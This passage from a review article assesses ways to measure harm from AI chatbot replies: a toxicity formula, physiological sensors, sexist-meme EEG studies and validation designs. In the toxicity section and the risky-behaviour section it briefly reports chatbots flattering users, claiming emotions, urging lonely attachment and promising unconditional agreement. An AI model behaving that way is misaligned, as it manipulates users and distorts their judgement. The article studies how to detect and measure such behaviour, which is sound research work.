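Berezin and colleagues leave the choice of *g* open but set two conditions. Toxicity must never fall when either score rises, and it must be zero when either score is zero. Their simplest example is the product, *g* = νσ. For a whole audience, toxicity can be a weighted sum:

*T* = *w*₁τ(*e*₁) + *w*₂τ(*e*₂) + … + *w*ₙτ(*e*ₙ)

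The weights add up to 1. They may reflect who is likely to see the message, or give more importance to vulnerable people and to those the message targets.

The next table applies the product to some invented scores.

| Event | ν | σ | νσ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Frank medical advice that the patient takes as proper care | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| The same advice, which another patient finds callous | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
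| Flattery that the user welcomes | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

A score based on stress alone would rank the medical advice as worse than the insult. Multiplying by ν corrects this for the first patient, and Berezin and colleagues describe such cases as "necessary but non-toxic discomfort". This improves on the stress score, and it would also keep tragic fiction and exposure therapy from being rated as toxic.

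The correction depends on how people see the message, because ν measures perceived violations. The second patient's advice scores ten times as high as the first patient's, although the words are the same and may be equally useful to both. Honest criticism would also count as toxic if its recipient thinks it out of line. For people who are used to abuse, the score can be too low. If a woman has come to regard her partner's insults as normal, ν may be close to zero however much they hurt her.

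The correction also depends on *g*. The two conditions would allow a function that equals σ whenever ν is above zero, which would give the first patient's advice a toxicity of 0.80. To rule out this function, the framework would need a further condition, for example that a small perceived violation can add only a small amount of toxicity.

#### What the framework scores as zero

Welcome flattery scores zero because it causes no stress, regardless of how it affects the user's judgement. The weighted sum is also zero unless someone else sees the message. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he did nothing wrong in a quarrel with his sister, and he shows her the reply. If her scores are ν = 0.7 and σ = 0.6, the toxicity for her is 0.42, and the total with equal weights is 0.21. If he keeps the reply to himself, she is not part of the audience and the total is zero, even though she may never get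 an apology.

The product is also zero for rudeness that people enjoy. In *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Comment Robert, a chatbot that posts unsolicited and sometimes harsh comments on the Chinese social network Weibo. More than 390,000 people have joined a "Robert Victims Alliance" to share screenshots of its remarks. A zero seems right for people who find the remarks funny, although Chen and colleagues also found hostility beneath some polite wording.

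Berezin and colleagues present the framework as a measure of toxicity, not a general moral theory, so they need not count flattery as toxic. That becomes a problem if a developer treats a low toxicity score as evidence that a chatbot is safe.

#### Attributing the stress

The definition of σ includes only stress that the message caused. Berezin and colleagues call stress objectively measurable and suggest estimating it from signals such as skin conductance, heart rate variability and pupil size, or from the way people reply. They concede that these indicators can be confounded, and that stress may coincide with a message without being caused by it. They say that anyone applying the framework must show, as far as the setting allows, that the message caused the stress, and should treat missing evidence as uncertainty rather than as an absence of stress.

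An evaluator could meet part of this requirement by showing the reply to a random half of her volunteers and a neutral reply to the others. The difference between the groups would estimate the average stress the reply caused, but the formula needs σ for each individual reader. Using averages instead can give the wrong toxicity. Suppose one reader finds a message offensive but stays calm (ν = 0.8, σ = 0), and another finds it upsetting but not improper (ν = 0, σ = 0.8). Both events have a toxicity of zero, but multiplying the average ν by the average σ (0.4 × 0.4) would give 0.16.

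The paper proposes this framework without testing it on data. It suggests that existing text classifiers could estimate ν, provided the developer states whose norms the classifier represents. Anyone proposing a sensor would then have to show that its estimate of σ adds something to a classifier that already works without it.

### Whether bodily reactions predict later symptoms

A bodily reaction that isn't itself a harm could still be useful if it predicts who will be unwell later. The evidence comes mainly from trauma research. In trauma-film experiments, volunteers watch footage of accidents or violence while sensors record their reactions. Over the following days, they keep a diary of any scenes that come back to them involuntarily.

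A stronger reaction does not consistently predict more of these intrusive memories. In some experiments, people's hearts slowed during the scenes that later came back to them, so scoring a fast heartbeat as distress would have classified those scenes as calming. The slowing may be part of the orienting response, since people are likely to remember what they attended to closely. Research ethics also requires that the memories be mild and fade quickly, as they tend to, so the method reveals little about lasting injury.

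Hospital studies have examined whether heart rate predicts a more serious outcome, post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers measured the heart rates of people arriving after accidents or assaults and checked months later who had developed the disorder. Some studies found faster heart rates in those who had, while others found no difference or slower ones. Pain, blood loss and medication also affect heart rate in an emergency department. The findings may not apply to people reading a chatbot's reply, because the patients had just been through an accident or assault.

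Even a consistent difference might be of little use for predicting which individuals will develop the disorder. If 10% of patients develop it, and 40% of those patients have a fast heart rate on arrival compared with 25% of the rest, only about 15% of the patients with fast heart rates would develop the disorder.

Content moderators, who review violent and sexual material for online platforms, are a closer comparison because they see it on a screen. Research on their mental health relies mainly on interviews and surveys, in which some moderators describe intrusive images, anxiety and emotional numbness. These accounts are good reason to take repeated exposure seriously, but without recordings from the time of exposure, they can't show whether a moderator's bodily reactions predicted later symptoms. Numbness could also weaken the recorded reactions, making them as hard to interpret as any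 other fading response. Surveys of current staff may also miss people who left because the work made them unwell.

### Measuring risky behaviour instead

Akpinar and colleagues assess AI responses rather than measuring users, so they do not need to infer harm from distress. They chose their eight risky behaviours partly because each is visible in a single AI response.

| Behaviour | What counts | What does not count |
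|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | Claims to have inner experience or to want to go on existing | Discussing theories of consciousness |
| Claiming human experience | Presenting a childhood, family or past as its own | Clearly framed stories |
| Claiming physical embodiment | Claims to have a body or to sit beside the user | Describing the computers it runs on |
| Claiming emotions | "I miss you" | "I'm happy to help" |
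| Attachment reinforcement | Asking the user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely | Neutral offers of further help |
| Human-replacement encouragement | Telling the user that an AI is better than friends or a therapist | Saying that it can complement other support |
| Unconditional-agreement promise | Promising always to take the user's side | A single supportive remark |
| Privacy-violation encouragement | Helping the user track someone secretly | General discussion of privacy |

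To train and test detectors, the researchers collected 47,062 responses from several AI models, using prompts meant to elicit these behaviours. Language models labelled the responses for each behaviour. A human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

The researchers compared four detectors. Two were classifiers that need little computing power, a simple linear one and a small neural network. The third, a judge, was a large language model that read each response. The fourth, a cascade, used the linear classifier to pick out suspicious responses and passed only those to the judge. In the table, precision is the share of a detector's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of true cases it found.

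| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Language-model judge | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The cascade had the highest F1 score and needed 73% fewer calls to the judge. All four detectors did worst on claims of emotion, where F1 was between 0.53 and 0.58. Risky behaviour was more common in the test responses than in ordinary conversations, so precision would probably be lower in everyday use.

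The researchers then tried the detectors on real conversations. The cascade flagged 14.9% of 6,237 responses in DelusionEval, a collection of chats from users whose conversations had shown signs of delusion. In WildChat, a broad sample of chatbot use, the reported rates were 1.5% for the cascade and 0.4% for the judge alone. The cascade flags a response only if the judge does too, so its rate should not be higher than the judge's, and the two figures may have been swapped. With either figure, the cascade's rate is much lower in WildChat than in DelusionEval.

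The flagged behaviours also came in clusters. After a response that reinforced attachment, the next response was 7.3 times as likely to do so as a response chosen at random. Akpinar and colleagues take this clustering as support for monitoring whole conversations, but it does not show that the behaviour escalates. If 10% of conversations contained a behaviour in 40% of their responses, at random, and the others never contained it, its overall rate would be 4%, but a flagged response would be followed by another 40% of the time. That is ten times the overall rate, without any conversation getting worse.

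With this approach, unlike with a sensor, anyone can check a flag by reading the response. It needs no recordings of users and measures something a developer can change directly. It can also flag a pleasant response as risky, which a distress score cannot do.

The eight behaviours cover a narrow range, though. They do not include false medical reassurance. They also leave out much of the flattery in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, because telling a user once that he was right is not a promise to always agree with him. The judge will also flag some conversations that do no damage. In a set of chats with the companion app Replika, it often flagged claims of physical embodiment, many of which came from stage directions that may have been part of role-play.

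The larger gap in the evidence is between the behaviours and their effects on users. Akpinar and colleagues cite the trial by Fang and colleagues among the evidence that human-like and emotionally engaging AI behaviour is linked to adverse outcomes. But in the trial's revised results, neither a more engaging voice nor more personal conversation had a significant effect. The trial did not vary the eight behaviours, so they may still be harmful. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether software can detect the behaviours, not whether the behaviours lead to harm, and they call for studies linking the behaviours to independently assessed outcomes in users.

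## Physiological measures tested on harmful and AI-generated content

The most thorough tests of physiological sensors on real harmful content used sexist memes. The memes came from social media, not AI, so the results are only indirect evidence about chatbots. The experiments on AI-generated material are smaller and examined trust, learning and emotion rather than harm.

### The EXIST 2026 recordings

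The competition's website, UNED's *EXIST 2026*, describes how the organisers collected the sensor data they released to competing teams. They used eye-tracking glasses, a Garmin smartwatch that measured heart rate, and an EEG headset with 16 electrodes. Viewers rested for two minutes to provide a baseline and rated their current mood. They then looked at 100 to 170 items in a session of about 45 minutes. Each item stayed on the screen until the viewer responded, followed by a three-second pause. Viewers also answered short questions about the content to check that they were paying attention.

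Arcos and colleagues showed 3,984 memes to 16 people in their twenties and thirties, with at least two people seeing each meme. They recorded heart rate in everyone, along with eye movements in eight people and EEG in the other eight. This produced 15,496 recordings, about 970 per person, so each viewer must have attended roughly six to ten sessions.

UNED says the viewers labelled the memes themselves, but Arcos and colleagues say they recorded reactions to memes that annotators had already labelled. Neither description mentions asking viewers how each meme made them feel. If annotators assigned the labels, a sensor reading that matches a label matches other people's opinion of whether the meme is sexist. Such a match is closer to a measure of offence than of distress, and it does not show whether the meme harmed anyone.

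### Reactions to sexist memes

The labels separate direct sexism, which expresses or promotes sexist ideas, from judgmental memes, which portray sexism to condemn it. *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila, 2026) gives the example of a judgmental meme about a family dinner where the father gets the biggest fish and the mother the smallest.

The table shows the averages Arcos and colleagues report for the three kinds of meme. The last row gives the number of fixations, or pauses of the gaze, divided by the viewing time.

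| Measure | Not sexist | Directly sexist | Condemning sexism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 13.7 s | 15.8 s | 17.6 s |
| Number of fixations | 40.3 | 44.4 | 50.3 |
| Blink duration | 267 ms | 261 ms | 263 ms |
| Fixations per second | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

People looked longest at the memes that condemn sexism, so a harm score based on viewing time would have been higher for those memes than for sexist ones. Arcos and colleagues interpret the longer times as higher cognitive load, which is more plausible than distress. But they did not control how complicated the memes were, and a meme that quotes a sexist remark and then mocks it may simply contain more words.

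The number of fixations adds little to this evidence. People moved their eyes at almost the same rate for all three kinds of meme, so they made more fixations mainly because they looked for longer.

The differences in viewing time are also small compared with the variation within each group. If viewing times followed a bell curve, a viewer would look longer at a randomly chosen condemning meme than at a randomly chosen non-sexist one about 60% of the time. For directly sexist memes, the figure would be about 56%. The differences are still statistically significant (p < 0.001), partly because there were thousands of recordings. The test was an analysis of variance, which in its ordinary form treats every recording as independent, although they all came from the same 16 people.

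Heart rate did not differ significantly between the kinds of meme. Arcos and colleagues suggest that static, brief memes may not activate the autonomic nervous system enough, but Bradley and colleagues found that still pictures shown for only six seconds slightly affected heart rate. The memes may also have been too mild, or attention may have slowed the heart while effort sped it up, and the two effects cancelled out.

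The right pupil was narrower when people viewed memes that treat women as objects (p = 0.036). Arcos and colleagues describe this as a known sign of aversion, but Bradley and colleagues found that pupils widen when people view unpleasant pictures. Brightness could explain the result, since the memes were not matched for it. But light and emotion normally change both pupils together, so an effect in one eye may well be due to chance or measurement error.

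In the EEG recordings, sexist memes were associated with lower power in the alpha, beta and gamma bands over the right front of the head. Arcos and colleagues tested five frequency bands at each of 16 electrodes, for a total of 80 comparisons, and marked those with p-values below 0.05. About four of the 80 would reach that threshold by chance. Muscle activity is another possible explanation, because electrodes on the forehead can pick up frowning. The paper lists filtering and baseline correction among its processing steps, but not the removal of signals from muscle activity or eye movements. The baseline was the two seconds before each meme, when the viewer might still have been reacting to the previous one.

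### How much the sensors improved classification

Arcos and colleagues then trained software to classify the memes, with and without the sensor data. They measured its performance by AUC, the accuracy index the National Research Council used for the polygraph. Here, AUC is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen sexist meme higher than a randomly chosen non-sexist one.

| Information used | Sexist or not | Direct or condemning | Type of sexism |
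|---|---|---|---|
| EEG only | 0.717 | – | – |
| Text only | 0.704 | – | – |
| Text and an AI description of the meme | 0.768 | 0.628 | 0.782 |
| The same, plus EEG | 0.783 | 0.634 | 0.779 |
| The same, plus EEG, eye tracking and heart rate | 0.794 | 0.655 | 0.784 |

EEG alone did about as well as the text. Adding data from all the sensors to the content raised the AUC from 0.768 to 0.794, so out of every 100 pairs of one sexist and one non-sexist meme, the software would rank two to three more correctly. If the scores followed bell curves and the software wrongly flagged 20% of non-sexist memes, it would detect about 62% of sexist ones with the sensors and 58% without them.

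The paper reports the improvement as statistically significant because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, but its table gives 0.768 ± 0.016 and 0.794 ± 0.019. The intervals overlap whether the ± values are 95% confidence intervals or standard deviations across the five rounds of testing. The gain could still be real, because both models classified the same memes and a paired comparison is more sensitive. That argument does not extend to classifying the type of sexism, where the sensors raised the AUC by only 0.002.

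Arcos and colleagues emphasise a 26.3% improvement in the F1 score for misogyny and non-sexual violence, from 0.259 to 0.327. Only 51 memes had that label, so each of the five rounds would have tested about ten of them. Annotators also agreed least on this category.

The combined model's design could also explain its gains. It uses the sensor data to weight each word of the text, then passes the weighted words to the final classifier. This gives it a second way to use the text, which the content-only model apparently lacks, so it might do better even if the sensor data were meaningless. Training it with the recordings shuffled between memes would test this.

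#### Comparison with simply asking people

To have incremental validity, the sensors would have to improve on asking the viewer whether the meme is sexist. Arcos and colleagues do not report this comparison, but the annotators' overall agreement of 0.282 allows a rough estimate.

Suppose each meme has its own probability that an annotator will call it sexist, and these probabilities vary enough to produce that agreement. One extra person's yes-or-no answer would then predict the majority label with an AUC of about 0.72, as good as the EEG. Two people's answers would reach about 0.80, slightly above the full system. The same model predicts that annotators would split three to three on about 15% of memes, which matches the observed share.

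Each meme's EEG data came from about two people. If they judged memes much as the annotators did, asking both of them one question would probably have worked as well as combining the sensors with the software, partly because the label is a summary of people's answers. Sensors could still detect something that answers miss, but a majority vote is the wrong standard for testing this because it would count any such detection as an error.

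### A null result from the same competition

Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, tested whether the released EEG data differed between sexist and non-sexist memes and found no sign of a difference. They reduced 80 features, the power in five frequency bands at each of 16 electrodes, to 21 components that kept about 95% of the variation. They then tested whether any weighted combination of those components differed between the two groups of memes.

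The main statistic was Wilks' λ, the share of variation that remains after separating the groups as well as possible. It was 0.9988 across 15,477 viewing sessions (p = 0.61), so the label accounted for 0.12% of the variation. Chance alone would produce about 0.14% with that many sessions and components. None of the 80 original features differed significantly after correction for the number of tests.

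EEG responses differed reliably between memes that promote sexism and memes that condemn it (p = 0.001), but this difference accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation. Viewing times also differed between the two kinds of meme, so the small EEG difference may come from how people read them.

### Why the two EEG analyses disagree

Fasulo and colleagues' test could detect only linear differences. If sexist memes lowered alpha power in one viewer and raised it by the same amount in another, the average would not change and the test would miss the effect. A more flexible model could detect it, but only if it could identify the viewer from the recording, so it would be of little use with viewers it was not trained on.

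Averaging over viewers reduces noise, but not enough to explain a gap this large. If scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.717 implies that the label accounts for about 13% of the variation in the software's scores for whole memes. With two viewers per meme and independent noise, the figure for a single viewing would be around 7%, nearly 60 times what Fasulo and colleagues found.

The two papers also differ in the number of sessions, and neither explains why. Arcos and colleagues report only 7,714 recordings with EEG, about half the 15,477 sessions in the other analysis. The larger figure is very close to the total for both experiments. If half of those sessions contained placeholder values instead of real EEG, any effect would look weaker. By the same rough calculation, an effect of the size implied by the AUC would still account for 3% to 4% of the variation.

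The two studies may also have grouped memes differently. Fasulo and colleagues counted 10,171 of their sessions, or 65.7%, as involving sexist memes. That matches the share of memes in the dataset that were either labelled sexist by a majority of annotators or tied. If they included the ties, annotators were evenly split on almost a quarter of the memes in their "sexist" group. Arcos and colleagues used majority labels, which separate sexist from non-sexist memes more clearly.

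Arcos and colleagues also used different features. Besides band power, they included statistics describing the EEG voltage over time, and they adjusted the features to make recordings more comparable. Some voltage statistics, such as the maximum, tend to rise with the length of a recording, so they could reflect how long someone looked at a meme. Viewing time probably can't explain the whole result, because it would give an AUC of only about 0.60 by itself.

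Arcos and colleagues trained the software on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, but they do not report whether they kept any viewers out of the training set. Since each person saw hundreds of memes, an ordinary random split would put the same people in both sets. EEG recordings also drift as electrodes shift or dry out, which can make one session distinguishable from another. If some sessions contained more sexist memes, the software could use these differences to predict which memes were sexist without detecting any reaction to sexism. The results therefore do not show that the software would work for new viewers, as a harm metric would have to.

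Together, the two analyses make a simple, general EEG response to sexist memes unlikely, though individuals may still have their own consistent responses. Fasulo and colleagues did not test gaze or heart rate, so their null result does not apply to those signals.

### What other teams' systems can show

Teams did not have to use the sensor data, and Fasulo and colleagues left it out. In the rankings for predicting the full spread of annotators' labels, their system came first at identifying the type of sexism in memes and fourth on the other two meme tasks. A strong result was therefore possible without sensor data, but the team did not test whether adding it would have helped.

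Munisamy and colleagues also left out the sensor data, but they did so because the test data contained 64 EEG features that were missing from the training data. Their decision is not evidence of whether the signals were informative, although the mismatch illustrates how fragile such a pipeline can be.

Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) used sensor data in their meme classifier. They averaged each signal over the people who had viewed an item, replaced missing values with zeros, and added markers to show which values were missing. They then built eight versions of the classifier to see which components mattered, a method called ablation. Ablation can isolate a component's contribution by removing it and leaving everything else unchanged. But they never compared versions that differed only in whether they used the sensor data, so the results can't show what the signals contributed.

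The most influential features mentioned are a language model's answers to questions such as whether a meme stereotypes women. Adding three such answers improved the score for detecting sexism on the development data from −0.473 to −0.448, where higher is better. On the official test, the improvement shrank to about 0.013.

Their work on videos also shows that gains during development may not hold on the official test. Keeping only the 300 most useful features raised the development score from −0.003 to 0.038. On the official test, that version scored −0.020, while the version with all the features scored 0.035. Arcos and colleagues report results only from the competition's training set, so their gain from sensors has not been checked on a comparable test.

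These three teams are a small sample of the 122 that submitted results, and other teams may have used the signals more successfully.

### AI-written health answers

Experiments on AI-generated content usually compare it with human work. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information*, asked 40 people in a laboratory to read 12 answers to health questions, some from human professionals and others from GPT-4o. The researchers also varied the labels, so an answer labelled as human could have come from GPT-4o, and vice versa.

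Participants trusted the AI-written answers slightly more than the human-written ones (3.85 against 3.62 on a five-point scale), but they trusted answers labelled as human more than those labelled as AI (3.80 against 3.67).

Sensors recorded heart activity, skin conductance at the fingers and skin temperature. Heart rate variability was higher for answers labeled as AI (p = 0.025). Skin temperature was higher both for answers labeled as AI (p = 0.029) and for answers that AI had actually written (p = 0.022). Heart rate and skin conductance did not differ significantly.

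Sun and colleagues interpret the same temperature result in opposite ways. When they present it, they suggest that warmer skin may mean more emotional arousal or stress, but in their discussion they say it suggests less. The recording doesn't establish either interpretation, and it is equally consistent with the AI answers being alarming or reassuring.

The differences may also be due to chance. The physiological analysis involved 18 tests, of which about one would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. Three did, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Sun and colleagues made no correction because most of the features were uncorrelated, but independent tests are more likely than correlated ones to produce at least one false positive. They also report correlations among heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature.

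None of the physiological features correlated significantly with trust. In tests on people left out of the training data, physiological signals explained 19% of the variation in trust scores with one type of model, but 8% or less with the other four. Eye movements were more useful. The best model using gaze alone distinguished high from low trust with 73% accuracy, and no model did better when the researchers added the physiological data.

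The best models also correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written an answer 65% of the time, with or without the physiological signals. The tests used new readers but apparently not new answers, so the models may have recognised particular texts from how people read them.

Even a good measure of trust would not measure harm, because it would not show whether the trusted answer was correct.

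### Learning from a chatbot

*In Situ Analysis of Electrodermal Activity from Students Learning* (2026) compared two ways of learning about sustainability. Forty-four teenagers spent eight minutes with a ChatGPT-based tutor and eight with a printed text, in random order, while a homemade finger sensor recorded their skin conductance. Hardware faults ruined 21 recordings, leaving 23.

Skin conductance responses were larger with the chatbot (p = 0.094), and the average level of skin conductance was lower (p = 0.095). The researchers count both results as significant because they set the threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. They also chose the direction of each test after looking at the data. They had predicted higher values with the chatbot on all five measures, including the average level. Tests that allowed for a difference in either direction would give p-values of about 0.19, which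 is weak evidence of any difference.

The paper links the larger responses to more positive emotion and the lower level to less mental effort, but neither conclusion follows. By the paper's own account, skin conductance is less dependable for valence than for arousal, and someone looking for harm could have interpreted the same responses as distress.

The activities also differed in ways that could affect the sensor readings. Each new chatbot message during the session may trigger an orienting response, and the teenagers may have moved their fingers more when using a laptop than when reading a page. Their ratings of pleasure, arousal and control did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the text.

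### AI-generated music

Different signals supported different conclusions in a music study by Nikolaj Fišer and colleagues, reported in *Scientists discover our bodies react differently to AI-generated music* (Petrova, 2025). The 88 participants watched the same 14 video clips. One group heard film music by human composers. The other two heard AI-generated music, made from detailed descriptions of the mood and instruments for one group and from simpler instructions based on emotion ratings for the other.

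Pupils were wider with both kinds of AI music than with human music. Everyone watched the same videos, so differences in brightness can't explain this. Listeners also said that both kinds of AI music made them feel more aroused. But the skin signal indicated lower arousal for the AI music generated from detailed instructions than for either of the other soundtracks. For that music, the pupil and skin measures would have led an evaluator to opposite conclusions about arousal.

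Listeners' pupils widened more with the AI music than with the human music, but the groups did not differ in how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, so the wider pupils are not evidence that the AI music upset anyone. They could reflect arousal or mental effort. They could also reflect novelty, because listeners found the human music significantly more familiar. The human soundtracks came from a database of existing film scores, and a newly composed human score might have widened pupils just as much.

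## What a validation study would have to show

None of the experiments on memes, health answers, tutoring or music was designed to validate a harm score. Researchers validating one would have to specify in advance which results would count against it. Otherwise, they could search the recordings for any difference between two sets of content and call it harm.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) introduced a version of this discipline to AI research. It separates a construct, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, from the data and assumptions used to estimate it. In COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, reoffending means a new arrest within two years, although people can offend without being arrested. Jacobs and Wallach also argue that disputes about how to measure fairness are often disputes about what fairness is. Disputes about how to measure harm are likewise often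 disputes about what harm is, such as whether frightening but useful advice counts as harmful.

Tests of AI models often lack this kind of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Just over half presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

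### Seven steps

The thresholds in this table are examples. Developers would have to choose their own before collecting data, and make them stricter for riskier uses.

| Step | The score passes if | The score fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | An outsider could tell which harm, readers and decisions it covers | The definition is vague, or changes after the results are in |
| 2. Reliability | Average scores from two separate panels correlate at 0.80 or more | The panels rank the replies differently |
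| 3. Convergence | Scores correlate at 0.40 or more with independent evidence of harm | Scores agree only with other sensor data |
| 4. Discrimination | Harm raises the score, and no rival cause has more than half as much effect | Arousal, novelty, effort or disagreement explains the result |
| 5. New conditions | The harm effect stays at least 80% as large with new people, content, languages and devices | It holds only for familiar readers or replies |
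| 6. Added value | Predictions improve on those from a text classifier and a short survey | The cheaper measures do as well alone |
| 7. Later outcomes | Scores predict who is worse off weeks later | Scores predict only how people feel that day |

A score that fails one of the first four steps isn't ready for the others. Failing the fifth may only narrow the claim, for example to English speakers wearing finger sensors.

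### Stating the claim

Medical regulators require a statement of this kind for biomarkers and call it the context of use. For a harm score, the statement might be: "In English-speaking adults, a reply's average score across 100 readers measures the needless distress the reply causes. Developers will use the score to choose between two versions of a chatbot." Needless distress would mean distress that does nothing to help the reader.

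Bean and colleagues recommend that developers also list what a measure excludes. A physiological measure of harm would exclude false reassurance, dependence on the chatbot and harm to people who never read the reply.

### Reliability and independent evidence

Before testing people, engineers can test the device. In medicine this is called analytical validation. It shows whether an instrument measures a physical quantity accurately, but not whether that quantity indicates harm. For skin conductance, they can connect the electrodes to resistors of known value. A 250-kilohm resistor should give a reading of 4.00 µS, and one of about 244 kilohms should give 4.09 µS. A device that cannot distinguish the two would miss a similarly small response to a chatbot's reply.

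The study would next have to show that different panels of readers produce similar average scores for the same replies. Suppose that differences between replies account for 4% of the variation in single readings, and the rest comes from differences between readers and from noise. A panel would then need about 96 people for its averages to reach a reliability of 0.80. A panel of ten would reach only 0.29.

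The evidence of harm must not come from the sensor, and should preferably be collected at another time. A bad mood or a hot room could affect both the sensor readings and a participant's answers to questions asked during the recording. An interview the next day, by someone who had not seen the recordings, would be better.

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix tests convergence and discrimination together. It requires at least two concepts, each measured by at least two methods. In this invented example, researchers use sensors and interviews to estimate both distress and mental effort for 200 replies. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and the others are correlations.

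The first matrix passes:

| | Sensor: distress | Sensor: effort | Interview: distress | Interview: effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: distress | (0.80) | | | |
| Sensor: effort | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Interview: distress | **0.55** | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Interview: effort | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.25 | (0.85) |

The correlations in bold are between two methods of measuring the same concept. They are higher than every correlation between distress and effort, whether those were measured by the same method or by different ones.

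The second matrix fails:

| | Sensor: distress | Sensor: effort | Interview: distress | Interview: effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: distress | (0.80) | | | |
| Sensor: effort | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Interview: distress | **0.35** | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Interview: effort | 0.40 | **0.45** | 0.25 | (0.85) |

Here the sensor's distress score correlates more strongly with reported effort (0.40) than with reported distress (0.35). The two sensor scores correlate at 0.70, although distress and effort are barely related in the interviews, so both scores probably measure much the same thing. With 200 replies, a correlation of 0.35 would still be highly significant, and a researcher who reported only that number could present this failure as a validation.

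*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same two requirements to AI benchmarks, such as tests of mathematical reasoning.

### The crossed experiment

In everyday content, harm tends to occur alongside other features that affect the body. Suppose 80% of harmful replies and 20% of harmless ones are exciting, and a score responds only to excitement, rising by 0.50 standard deviations when a reply is exciting. Harmful replies would then score 0.30 standard deviations higher on average, even though the score doesn't respond to harm. The central experiment prevents this by making every combination of the relevant factors equally common.

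There are four factors, each with two levels: harmful or harmless, high or low arousal, novel or familiar in form, and agreeing or disagreeing with the reader. Together they give 16 combinations. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to resign from her job. Four of the calm, familiar versions of its reply could be:

| | Agrees with her | Disagrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "Your savings would last six months, so you can afford to resign." | "Your savings would last only six months, so it's safer to wait." |
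| Harmful | "Resign. Nobody there will notice you've gone." | "Stay. Nobody else would hire you." |

For the high-arousal version, the writers could put the same advice into a vivid scene in which she walks out of a meeting. For the novel version, they could write it as a limerick or a weather forecast. Each reader would need eight different unusual forms, because a form is less surprising the second time. All versions should be about equally long and difficult. A separate group of readers should confirm that the harmful versions leave people feeling worse the next day and that the high-arousal versions are exciting.

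With 16 questions, each in 16 versions, one for each combination, every reader can see each question and each combination once. The pairings of question and version, and their order, vary between readers so that no combination benefits from an easy question or an early position.

The analysis has to treat both readers and questions as samples from larger groups. For reader *i* and question *j*, the model is:

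score = *b*₀ + (*b*₁ + *r*ᵢ + *q*ⱼ) × harm + *b*₂ × arousal + *b*₃ × novelty + *b*₄ × disagreement + interactions + *R*ᵢ + *Q*ⱼ + error

Each factor is −½ at one level and +½ at the other, so *b*₁ is the average difference between harmful and harmless replies. *R*ᵢ is the reader's general tendency to score high, and *r*ᵢ is how much more than average that reader responds to harm. *Q*ⱼ and *q*ⱼ are the corresponding terms for the question. Arousal, novelty and disagreement also need terms like *r*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ, omitted here for brevity.

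Researchers often leave out the question terms, which can make a result look much more certain than it is. Suppose each reader sees 16 replies and the true harm effect is 0.20 standard deviations of the noise in a single reading. Suppose also that the effect's standard deviation is 0.30 between readers and 0.50 between questions.

| Readers | Questions | Approximate 95% interval if the estimate is 0.20 |
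|---|---|---|
| 160 | 16 | −0.06 to 0.46 |
| 1,600 | 16 | −0.05 to 0.45 |
| 160 | 64 | 0.05 to 0.35 |

An analysis of the first design without question terms would give an interval of 0.11 to 0.29. That would be evidence about only those 16 questions, however solid it looks. Writing four times as many questions would help the study generalize beyond them, but recruiting ten times as many readers would hardly help.

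To pass, a measure must show a harm effect clearly above zero. This effect must persist when the reply is calm, familiar and in agreement with the reader, because a measure that detects harm only in exciting replies would miss cruelty expressed calmly. The effects of arousal, novelty and disagreement must each lie within ±0.10, half the size of the harm effect.

The 90% interval for the arousal effect has to fit inside the ±0.10 range. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small study could miss a large effect. Showing that a signal does not respond to arousal takes far more data than showing that it does. If the arousal effect varies as much as the harm effect does, an experiment with 160 readers would need at least 160 questions, and even then it would pass only if the estimate were almost exactly zero.

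### New people, content, languages and devices

Researchers should set aside some readers and some questions from the start, then test the score only on those readers' reactions to those questions. This avoids the weakness of an ordinary random split.

To test the measure in another language, native speakers would have to write new replies rather than translate the existing ones, because an insult that is mild in one language may be severe in another. They would then have to check how harmful the new replies are. Switching from finger electrodes to a wristband also requires a new test, even if the software is identical.

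Research on pain gives an idea of how hard validation is. Even though experimenters can control the painful stimulus, doctors still rely mainly on what patients report, and researchers still run competitions to test how well sensors can detect pain.

AI4PAIN's *Data and Protocol* describes the 2026 competition. Teams receive recordings of skin conductance, blood volume pulse, breathing and blood oxygen from 65 people, and classify each sample as no pain, hand pain or arm pain. The organisers keep the labels for 12 people secret and rank teams only on those people. This is a proper test on new people, but the sample is small. If a system's accuracy averaged 70% and varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 60% to 80%.

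A winning system also might not measure pain. The same heat hurts some people more than others, so software could detect exactly when and where the heat was applied without measuring how much it hurt. Similarly, a harm score could identify insulting replies without identifying who was hurt by them.

### Added value over cheaper measures

A score can predict harm without adding anything to what another measure already predicts. Suppose a text classifier correlates at 0.50 with how readers are doing a month later, and so explains 25% of the variation, while a sensor score correlates at 0.35 and would explain about 12% on its own.

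| Correlation between sensor and classifier | Variation explained by both together | Gain from the sensor |
|---|---|---|
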